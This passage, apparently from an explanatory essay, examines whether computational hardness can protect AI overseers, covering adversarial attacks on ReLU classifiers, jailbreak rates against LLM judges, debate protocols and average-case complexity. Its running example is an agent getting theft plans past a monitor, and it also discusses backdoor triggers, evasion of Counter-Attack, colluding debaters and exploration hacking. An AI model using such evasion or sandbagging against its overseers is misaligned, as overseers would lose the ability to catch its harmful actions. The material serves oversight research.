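But a network also accepts fractions. If the attacker sets every choice to ½, each check has s = 1.5 and counts as passed. Wurm prevents this by counting a literal only to the extent that its value exceeds ½. A value of ½ then contributes nothing, and no fractional plan scores higher than the yes/no plan it rounds to. With 50 choices and 200 checks, this network needs 601 units besides its inputs.

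Marro and Lombardi use a similar network to turn 3-SAT into an attack:

1. The original input has ½ in every position, and ε is also ½. The attacker can therefore reach every combination of values between 0 and 1.
2. The network rejects the original input.
3. It accepts any other input exactly when the plan that the input rounds to passes every check.

An adversarial example exists exactly when some plan passes the whole checklist, so an attack that worked quickly on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is also in NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed example.

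This worst-case hardness remains even for simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether a network can produce a given kind of output is NP-hard even for a network with just one layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks that are only four units wide.

Adding random noise to a network's weights doesn't remove the hardness either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks in which every weight is shifted slightly at random. Under a standard assumption a little stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verification method is fast on average over this noise for every starting network. So the hardness doesn't depend on perfectly tuned weights. But the hard networks are still built from formulas, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical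 trained networks are hard to verify.

### How good are heuristic attacks?

Marro and Lombardi also measured how close practical attacks come to the best possible one. They used about 2,300 images each from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained nine networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. They ran seven heuristic attacks on every image and kept the smallest change that fooled the network. An exact solver then calculated the true distance to the decision boundary.

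On average, the pool overestimated this distance by 2.04 to 4.65 per cent, depending on the images and the attack settings. If the smallest change that could fool a network was 10 steps per colour value, an overestimate of 4.65 per cent would be less than half a step. A faster version of the pool did about as well as a slower one and took roughly 8 hours on one desktop computer. The full experiment with the slower version and the exact solver took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

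These averages leave out the images for which the exact solver could not establish the true distance, about 12 per cent for MNIST and 16 per cent for CIFAR10. The heuristics might have done worse on those. The networks also had to be tiny for the exact solver to handle them, and they were often inaccurate. Still, attacking these trained networks was usually far easier than the worst case.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example is hard, but the theorem is about guaranteeing that no closer example exists, and an attacker doesn't need that guarantee. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a safe radius within a factor of about ln n of the true distance for every network with n neurons. With 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7. The theorem also uses a different measure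 of distance, the sum of all the changes to the input.

Some related running-time bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and lost that support in October 2026. One is in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that simple enumeration is essentially the best method for several verification problems.

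People designed the attacks in Marro and Lombardi's pool, but an attacker can also learn its attacks. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attacker trained to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human, after training with less than 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo had used. KataGo's skill did not make it hard to exploit, and the essay predicts that AI overseers will have the same weakness.

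### Is it harder to defend than to attack?

Marro and Lombardi proved that making a network robust during training is probably harder in the worst case than attacking it. The two sides have to answer different questions:

- **Attacker:** is there a change to this input that fools the network?
- **Developer:** is there a setting of the network's parameters for which *no* allowed change fools it?

The developer can't easily check a promising setting, because that requires proving that the attacker's search would fail. Marro and Lombardi showed that the developer's problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to NP problems along the way. Complexity theorists believe that this class is larger than NP. If so, even a computer that could solve SAT instantly could not solve every robust-training problem efficiently.

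They suggest that this explains why researchers have broken so many published defences. It may be part of the explanation, but they acknowledge that this theorem, too, is about the worst case. A network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust, much like the policy that refuses every request. In the proof, the developer can't choose such a network, because only certain parameters can change and each must be 0 or 1. Real developers have more options, such as changing the design or the training data.

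The attackers' success also has simpler explanations. An attacker can concentrate on one input, while the developer has to protect a large number of them without making the network much less accurate. The developer would face these disadvantages even if P = NP.

A company that gets its overseer from someone else has a similar problem, because the supplier could have trained the network to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears in the input. Wurm proved that deciding whether such a trigger can be built from a fixed set of values is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete, but points out that a problem of this kind can still have easy instances.

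### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi found that a defender can reverse the asymmetry by waiting until an input arrives. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on each input. If the attack finds a change of at most ε that alters the classifier's answer, Counter-Attack flags the input for a person or a slower model to examine.

Suppose an overseer gives each payment a risk score between 0 and 1 and approves it if the score is below 0.5. The agent has a payment that scores 0.55, and small changes can bring it down to 0.49. With ε = 0.1, Counter-Attack checks all scores from 0.39 to 0.59. Scores of 0.5 and above lead to rejection, so it flags the payment. In general, if a small change turned a rejected input into an accepted one, reversing that change gets it rejected again, and an exact search will find the reversal.

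To avoid the flag, the agent has to lower the score by more than 0.15, to below 0.4. In general, it needs the network to accept both an input and that input's whole neighbourhood. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such an input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, whereas running the exact check is only NP-hard.

In this example, though, the agent can find a suitable score immediately. The theorem doesn't prevent that, and Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy if the attacker can make changes much larger than ε. The exact check could also take too long on a large network. A heuristic check is faster and flags an input only if it finds a nearby one that gets a different answer, but it may miss some inputs it should flag. The company would also have to pay people to review honest payments near the boundary.

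### Attacks that are guaranteed to be efficient

All the hardness results above leave open whether someone could design a classifier that efficient attackers usually fail to fool. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that under certain conditions nobody can. Their theorem requires that:

- the components of an input are independent of one another, which makes the inputs a product distribution;
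- the classifier is wrong on at least some constant share of inputs, such as 1 per cent;
- the size of a change is the number of components that the attacker alters.

An attacker can then find a misclassified input in polynomial time from almost any starting input, by altering on the order of √n of its n components. The attacker must be able to query the classifier, find out the correct answers and draw sample inputs, but doesn't need to see inside the classifier.

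The theorem builds on concentration of measure, a fact about probability. Suppose an input is a list of 10,000 fair coin flips, and the classifier is wrong whenever there are at least 5,117 heads, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. But 99 per cent of lists have at least 4,884 heads, so changing at most 233 flips in any of them can make the classifier wrong. More generally, a standard inequality shows that for *any* set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the lists, 99 per cent of lists are within about 300 changes of an error.

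Concentration of measure shows that these nearby errors exist, but not that an attacker can find them efficiently. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave an efficient method for finding them, based on earlier work on how to bias a group's coin tosses. The method works for every classifier that meets the conditions, even one designed to make attacks hard, so defenders of these classifiers can't rely on the search taking too much computation.

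Real inputs rarely meet the first condition because their parts are usually correlated. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a plan that uses one small invoice to split up a payment is more likely to use others. Classifiers protected by cryptographic assumptions also fall outside the theorem. The theorem is of little use for a plan with only 50 choices, since changing √50 of them, or about seven, could already produce a very different plan, even before allowing for the constant factor.

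The theorem matters when an attacker has to stay close to a particular input, but it may not matter when the attacker can submit anything. For example, if 1 per cent of random plans are thefts that the overseer accepts, an agent that draws plans at random can expect to find one after about 100 tries.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Verification tools try either to find an adversarial example or to prove that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 such tools. One set of tests consisted of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, written as ReLU networks much like those in the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100, much as MiniSat solved random formulas of similar size.

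The competition also included image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, the leading verifier examined 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of these networks.

| Images and largest change per colour value | Classified correctly | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10, 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
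| CIFAR10, 2 steps, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR10, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Across all six networks, the verifier settled 95 per cent of the cases. For the images it proved robust, no attack within the limit can succeed, however much computing power the attacker has. In the third row, at least 20 per cent of the images were correctly classified but shown to have an adversarial example. Computational difficulty accounts for only the last column, where it kept the defender from getting a proof. The best tool in the competition solved 63.3 per cent of the 60 cases from these networks, a set chosen to include many difficult ones.

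Another set of tests, closer to AI oversight, used two small networks that classify sentences, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. Each sentence becomes a list of 30 numbers, and the tools checked whether the network gave the right answer throughout a region containing many rewordings of that sentence. The two best tools resolved all 1,080 cases within the limit of 20 seconds per case, proving 418 regions safe and finding errors in the other 662. Some of these errors may not matter in practice, because a point in the region need not correspond to a real sentence.

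AI is also improving these tools. AI wrote the code for Vibecheck, which came second overall. But a company should be careful about relying on a single verifier. In the main track, the fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Unlike the SAT Competition, this contest doesn't yet require a certificate when a tool claims that no counterexample exists.

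### Language models as judges

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than the language models that companies use as judges. Most of the available evidence about those models comes from attacking them and counting how often the attacks succeed.

Some judges make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 AI responses that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. A classifier trained for the task caught 97 per cent of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6 and 65 per cent. When the researchers altered the responses but left the harmful text untouched, the chat models changed their verdicts between 57 and 100 per cent of the time.

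Larger models aren't necessarily safer judges. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time against a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 72.3 per cent against one with 27 billion. The rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were lower, between 25.3 and 45.7 per cent. Those two models are old and newer ones may do better, but even 25.3 per cent is a high rate when an attacker needs only one success.

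Attacks developed against one open model also worked on another between 50.5 and 62.6 per cent of the time, so a company can't assume that a judge is safe just because the attacker has never practised on it.

According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the choice of prompt template alone can change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. NP-hardness can't explain this difference, because rewording the prompt doesn't change the attack's complexity class. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested eight defences against 15 attacks and found that none offered the best balance of robustness, usefulness and cost.

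Published attack success rates can be wrong when an AI judge decides which attacks succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for judges' false alarms substantially reduced the success rates of several attacks on language models. To test its own judge, a company should therefore compare the judge's verdicts with human labels, including on outputs deliberately altered to fool the judge.

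## Does debate need the dishonest side to be computationally weak?

An overseer working alone has to find the flaw in a bad output. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving it help from a second AI system. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

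Most of the theorems about debate place no limit on the dishonest debater's computing power, even though the debate proposal depends on what sounds like another hardness argument, the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The difficult question is how much computing power the honest debater needs.

### Counting the plans that pass

Suppose the company wants to know how many of the 2⁵⁰ possible theft plans would pass its checklist. The judge can check one plan but not all of them. Alice, one of the debaters, answers that 2,800 would pass.

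1. Alice splits her total by the first choice. She says that 1,500 of the passing plans have x₁ set to yes and 1,300 have it set to no.
2. Bob, the other debater, picks the half whose count he disputes.
3. Alice splits that count by the second choice, and they continue until all 50 choices are fixed.
4. One plan is left, which Alice says either passes or fails. The judge checks it.

The judge makes sure the halves always add up to Alice's total, so if her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. If Bob can count, he picks a wrong half every time, and Alice ends up making a false claim about a single plan. If her total is right and she keeps counting correctly, Bob can't win. The judge does 50 additions and checks one plan.

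Irving and colleagues describe a similar debate about the number of primes in a range. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. Any such problem can be turned into a game in which Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes:

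∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's procedure. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ by Bob, she has another statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, the formula describes a problem in NP, and x₀ is the witness.

The theorem needs a very strong honest debater, but it lets the dishonest one have any amount of computing power. Extra power doesn't help a liar, because nobody can win from a lost position against perfect play. To play perfectly in the example, Bob must count how many of up to 2⁴⁹ plans pass. With 200 choices, no known method could do this for every checklist in a reasonable time.

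Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which search programs debated which digit an image showed. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels. When the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, so the liar still won on about one image in nine.

### When neither side can find the flaw

If both debaters have limited computing power, computational hardness can help the liar. For example, Alice might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Bob can quickly tell that she is wrong with the Miller–Rabin test, which detects composite numbers without finding their factors.

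To defend her claim, Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to pick the range where she is wrong, but to find it he would have to factor the number, and the widely used RSA cryptosystem relies on nobody being able to do that. If he guesses, he has about a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides his chosen range into ten smaller ones, and they repeat the process until they reach a single number after about 300 rounds. Unless Bob guessed right every time, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰⁰, the judge sees that this number is not a factor, and Alice wins.

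Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, and her lie took almost no computation, so limiting her computing power would not help much. Bob, who is telling the truth, has to solve the hard problem.

A long argument for a harmful plan could hide a flaw in the same way as an argument that a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test can check whether a number is prime without a debate, but the judge might have no equivalent test for the plan.

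### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring arguments that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Suppose Alice reports that all 10,000 of last year's payments followed the company's rules, and gives one line of reasoning for each. If her conclusion is false, at least one line must be false, and Bob can find it by checking the lines one at a time. This takes about as much work as writing an honest report. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let Alice support a false conclusion with only correct lines.

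For a computation of T steps, the honest debaters need about T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The theorem holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second protocol has Alice state the probability that a person would say yes at each step. If Bob disputes one of these probabilities, human raters resolve the dispute. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how strongly small errors in the probabilities can affect the final answer. Even a constant number of ratings can be impractically large. For K = 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although a tighter analysis could probably reduce this. The honest side is then guaranteed to win at least three in five debates on average, and repeating the debate improves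 its chances.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument, however long it is. If she also has to find a solution, such as a plan that meets many requirements, the theorem limits only the work she does after finding it, so an honest debater could still get stuck on an NP-hard search.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) introduces *prover-estimator debate*, which returns to short debates that follow one branch of an argument but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick one subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low.

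In the prime-number example, Bob can give each range a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 10 per cent is too high. In a simplified version of the scoring, she gains 0.1 points if the range has no factor and loses 0.9 if it has one. Since she doesn't know where the factor is, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her obfuscated argument no longer earns her anything on average.

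The drawback is that an honest prover can also lose if her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. The protocol therefore needs arguments that are *ρ-stable*. This means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Some examples:

| Claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most of 99 records show the supplier is genuine (66 do) | 17 | 3.9 |
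| Most of 99 records show the supplier is genuine (50 do) | 1 | 50 |
| All 300 payments are honest | 1 | 300 |
| At least one of 300 payments is a theft (exactly one is) | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, only an error about one particular payment could overturn the claim, so Alice can point to that payment. In the third row, an error about any of the 300 payments could overturn it. The protocol may reject the claim that all the payments are honest even if it is true. This failure is safe, but an auditor often needs to establish that kind of claim.

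Prover-estimator debate is the protocol in which the dishonest side's computing power matters most. An honest prover can win against an estimator of any size. But the guarantee against a dishonest prover covers only strategies from a chosen class, such as all neural networks of a given size, and the honest estimator may need more computation than the prover.

How much more compute the estimator needs than the prover depends on the number of subclaims per round (q), the number of rounds (d), the length of the question in bits (n) and the permitted error in the score (η). The proof uses an estimator with about q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η² components, each of which may run the prover's strategy once. With five subclaims per round, three rounds, 1,000-bit questions, ρ = 2 and a target of 95 per cent correct answers, the estimator has about 4 × 10¹⁵ components, ignoring constant factors. A smaller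 estimator might be enough, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The 95 per cent target is also an average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. If one payment in a hundred is a theft, a prover could be wrong about every theft and still meet it.

Another reason for caution is that the paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem. The error came from the original definition of stability. By contrast, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had used Lean to check their theorem about varying human judgements.

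### Catching a lie with a known probability

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced the average-case guarantee with one that holds for every question. Their protocol works like this:

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, Alice loses.
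3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, a person checks the last subclaim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 records show that a supplier is genuine, but most records don't. At most 49 records can then show it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a false one is at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent. In general, each round keeps the debate on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so Alice loses a d-round debate about a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses.

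With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. A company that runs 293 debates will catch one with 99 per cent probability, while an honest Alice can win them all. With 99 subclaims per round, checking everything at the bottom level would take 99³ = 970,299 human judgements. However, the number of debates stays low only if each debate is short. With ten rounds, the same guarantee takes about 4.8 million debates.

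Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so obfuscation doesn't stop him. Alice's argument about ten ranges would fail the sensitivity test at ρ = 4, because one error in any of the ten would overturn it. If her number were prime, she could instead report 99 runs of the Miller–Rabin test with random settings. All of them would return "prime", and 50 would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is about 2.

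Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. For an argument with sensitivity ρ in every round, any reliable method needs on the order of ρᵈ verdicts. This limit is on the number of questions put to people rather than the amount of computation, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP and faster computers won't remove it.

For some computations, an opponent may be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols with a single AI prover. Li and colleagues say these work when errors in a small share of the human judgements can't change the result, or when the judgements have a special algebraic structure.

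### Do the proofs cover learned strategies?

| Protocol | What the honest side needs | Limit on the dishonest side | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original debate | enough power to play perfectly | none | correct on every question in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate | polynomial time and a complete argument that people could check | none | holds for every question |
| Prover-estimator debate | a stable argument for the prover, or extra computation for the estimator | provers must belong to a chosen class; no limit on estimators | correct on most questions, on average |
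| Li and colleagues' protocol | a prover that can answer every subclaim and keep sensitivity low | none | catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per debate |

A theorem that covers every possible strategy also covers learned ones, however long an attacker has practised and however well it can predict the judge. Three of these protocols also protect the particular question under debate, which NP-hardness does not.

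Prover-estimator debate covers learned provers only if they belong to the chosen class. The right estimator may also differ for each prover, so if a prover changes its strategy after more training, the company may need a new estimator.

All these guarantees also assume that the other participants do their part. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they might cooperate to get a theft approved. Li and colleagues' protocol can avoid this problem when the rule for combining subclaims is explicit. Bob then only has to solve an optimisation problem and make a random choice, so the company could give his job to an ordinary program. The company would still have to trust the person who checks the final subclaim.

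### What a few misjudged debates can cost

In most of this theory, the debaters already know how the judge will decide. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters that have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. They argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems, because it still runs on a physical computer. If an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does with protein folding, it has probably learned something about the instances found in nature. They therefore think that AI's advantage over people may come more from learning than from computing power.

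A learned attacker has the same advantage over a checklist. For debate, this advantage raises the question of how well an AI system can learn the truth from a judge who is sometimes wrong.

Suppose the company keeps asking whether a supplier is genuine. Exactly one of 40 documents proves it if the supplier is genuine, and none does otherwise, but the debaters don't know which document would be the proof. They present two documents in each debate, and the judge says yes if either is the proof. With a perfect judge, they can try all the documents in 20 debates. If they alternate between answering "genuine" and "not genuine" until then, they make 10 mistakes.

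If the judge might overlook the right document up to five times, the debaters can't rule out a document until they have presented it six times. They therefore need 120 debates and may make 60 mistakes.

Lechner and colleagues proved that this can happen more generally. Let d be the most mistakes the best deterministic strategy can make with a perfect judge. For every d, there are problems on which k misjudged debates force every learner to make on the order of dk mistakes. They also gave a strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average for any problem with a finite d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes when k is large.

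Lechner and colleagues found a case in which debaters that cooperate to learn make at most one mistake, while opposing debaters can be wrong half the time. But the opposing debaters in that example only had to be optimal in the worst case, so one of them could ignore easy lessons that a better opponent would have learned from. The model also leaves out a risk of cooperation that Irving and colleagues warned about. If both debaters could be rewarded together, they might agree on the same lie.

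### Will training produce honest debaters?

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer must defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
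3. Its error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong case along these lines. They think the main obstacle to the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain successful strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. Bob might know how to refute one of Alice's lies but never do it. Training would then look finished from the scores, even though a better reply existed. They know of no robust way to rule this out.

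Even cooperative training could fail through a possible cycle that Irving and colleagues describe, in which both debaters become honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, and then start losing to a debater that lies again. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

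The proof for prover-estimator debate has another gap. It shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure for building one, but the procedure needs the correct answers and takes exponential time. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, suggests that this is probably unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a fast procedure exists. So computational hardness could still prevent training from finding the honest strategy.

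The second claim depends on the judges. In the theorems, human judgement defines the correct answer to each basic question. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry more about systematic ones. If reviewers always trust a forged letterhead, Alice can build her argument on forged letters, and repeating the debate 293 times will give the same wrong result. The persuasion experiments described earlier, in which people could barely tell when an AI was making things up, suggest that such errors may be common.

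Stable arguments may also be rare. UK AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable step. For instance, a payment may have 99 supporting records, but none of them matters if the bank account doesn't belong to the supplier.

Some truths may be impossible to defend in a debate. Buhl and colleagues point out that an AI might know something only through heuristics it learned from many examples. A model that has seen millions of invoices might recognise a fake without being able to explain how, and could then lose a debate even though it was right. An attacker that has learned to write convincing fakes doesn't have to explain its method.

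The fourth claim limits where a company could use debate. Buhl and colleagues' research agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, after which the developers reset the machines. The developers use the agent's report only if it passes repeated debates. A few bad answers should do little damage in that setting, but a purchasing agent that can empty a bank account with one payment would need a much lower error rate.

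## When does hardness hold against every efficient attacker?

Most of the debate protocols work even if the liar has unlimited computing power. Most ciphers, by contrast, could be broken by an attacker with unlimited time. Their designers want every efficient attacker to fail on almost every key, even an attacker trained on billions of other keys. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this, so cryptographers rely on stronger assumptions about random instances.

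### What it means to be hard on average

A distributional problem is a pair (L, D), where L is a decision problem and D gives a probability distribution Dₙ over the inputs of each size n. In the purchasing example, L is the problem of deciding whether any theft passes a given checklist, and Dₙ could describe how often the company's auditors write each checklist with n choices. Theorists usually require D to be samplable, meaning that an efficient program can generate random inputs from it.

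Averages make it tricky to define "easy on average". Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every checklist except one in 2ⁿ, on which it takes 2ⁿ steps. With 50 choices, it takes 2,501 steps on average. If a second algorithm takes the square of that number of steps on each checklist, its average is over a million billion, even though it finishes quickly on nearly all of them. Leonid Levin's definition, which Bogdanov and Trevisan explain in *Average-Case Complexity*, requires only that long running times be rare. If an algorithm takes t(x) steps on input x, it is efficient on average when some polynomial p and some ε > 0 satisfy

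Pr[t(x) ≥ T] ≤ p(n) / T^ε

for every n and every T.

A defender needs more than the absence of such an algorithm. An attack that breaks one key in a hundred within a second and never finishes on the others isn't efficient on average, but nobody should use a cipher with that weakness. Adi Shamir made this point in 1979. Cryptographers therefore start from one-way functions. A function f is one-way if an efficient program can compute f(x), but every efficient randomised algorithm M satisfies

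Pr[M(f(x)) outputs some x′ with f(x′) = f(x)] < ε(n)

Here x is a random string of n bits, and ε(n) is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. A well-known candidate is multiplying two large random primes, since nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

This definition also covers learned attackers. Anyone can choose x and compute f(x), so an attacker can make as many solved practice instances as it likes. But if the training takes polynomial time, training followed by the attack is an efficient algorithm, so it must fail. A stronger version of the definition lets the attacker use a different program for each n, which also covers an attacker that was trained beforehand.

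### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) described five possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists knew at the time.

| World | What is true there | What an overseer could rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | no computational barrier, if success is easy to check |
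| Heuristica | some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average for samplable distributions | hard instances that take great effort to find |
| Pessiland | some random instances are hard, but there are no one-way functions | hard instances to which nobody knows the answer |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | hard instances with known answers, and digital signatures |
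| Cryptomania | public-key cryptography exists | all of this, and secrets that strangers can agree on in public |

Assuming P ≠ NP rules out only Algorithmica. If we live in Heuristica, all four premises of the argument from NP-hardness can be true and an attacker can still beat most of the checklists that any efficient process produces.

Impagliazzo imagined a teacher, Grouse, who tries to embarrass the young Gauss with problems he can't solve. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. Auditors who search for checklists that defeat a copy of the attacker would be in Grouse's position, and could stay ahead only by using much more resources than the attacker. Impagliazzo warned that people who want to break a system will usually use more resources than its ordinary users.

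Impagliazzo called Pessiland the "worst of all possible worlds" because people there can generate hard problems but can't generate them together with their solutions. An overseer might still be able to use such problems, since auditors don't need to know of a theft that would pass their checklist. But they would have to build the checklist from hard random instances and still let honest purchases through. They also couldn't use a secret to tell an authorised employee from an impostor, because that requires hard problems to which one side knows the answer.

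Minicrypt is the first of Impagliazzo's worlds with dependable protection of that kind. He thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania but called the evidence fragile. In 1995, all the public-key systems that people believed secure were variants of a few schemes from number theory.

Irving's 2025 talk *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* applies this way of thinking to AI alignment. It contrasts "Adversaria", where capable systems look for every gap in their oversight, with "Basinland", where training that starts out roughly right can go on to align a system fully. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Computational barriers matter mainly in Adversaria, where defences have to withstand deliberate attack.

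### Why P ≠ NP has not been enough

To derive average-case hardness from P ≠ NP, theorists would like a worst-case to average-case reduction, a procedure that solves every 3-SAT formula using any program that solves most random instances of some other NP problem. If one existed, a fast program for most of those random instances would give a fast method for all of 3-SAT, so P ≠ NP would make the random instances hard. Strictly, the assumption would also have to rule out fast randomised algorithms for 3-SAT.

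Such reductions exist for some larger complexity classes. For NP, Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow found an obstacle. Suppose a reduction turns any formula into ten random questions, writes all ten before it sees any answers, and then works out whether the formula has a solution. A powerful helper whom nobody trusts could then prove to a checker that a formula has *no* solution:

1. The checker runs the reduction 10,000 times with fresh random choices and sends the helper all 100,000 questions.
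2. The helper answers each question and supplies a witness for every yes. It can therefore lie only by answering no when the truth is yes.
3. The checker knows in advance what share of random questions have the answer yes, say 30 per cent. It expects about 3,000 yeses among the first questions of the 10,000 runs, give or take about 50, and the same among the second questions, and so on.
4. If the formula does have a solution, the helper must lie at least once in every run to hide it. That makes at least 10,000 lies, so at least one of the ten groups is missing 1,000 or more yeses, and the checker notices.

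Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a kind of short proof that theorists think can't exist in general. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's argument works only if each question has the same distribution for every formula, a restriction that Bogdanov and Trevisan later removed. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) restates their theorem, which covers every reduction that starts from an NP-hard problem and fixes its questions in advance. If such a reduction existed, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above P and NP, would collapse to its third level.

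This is a barrier to one method of proof, and it doesn't show that random instances are easy. Someone might still find a reduction in which each question depends on the previous answers, or one that uses the solver's code. *Average-Case Complexity* lists both possibilities as open.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) gets around a related barrier for learning with a learning problem built from SAT. For each formula, a hidden function outputs an encoded version of the formula's first satisfying assignment, one position at a time. Each useful example includes the formula itself.

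- A learner with unlimited time needs only a few examples, because it can solve the formula.
- An efficient learner with about n examples can decode the solution from the positions it has seen.
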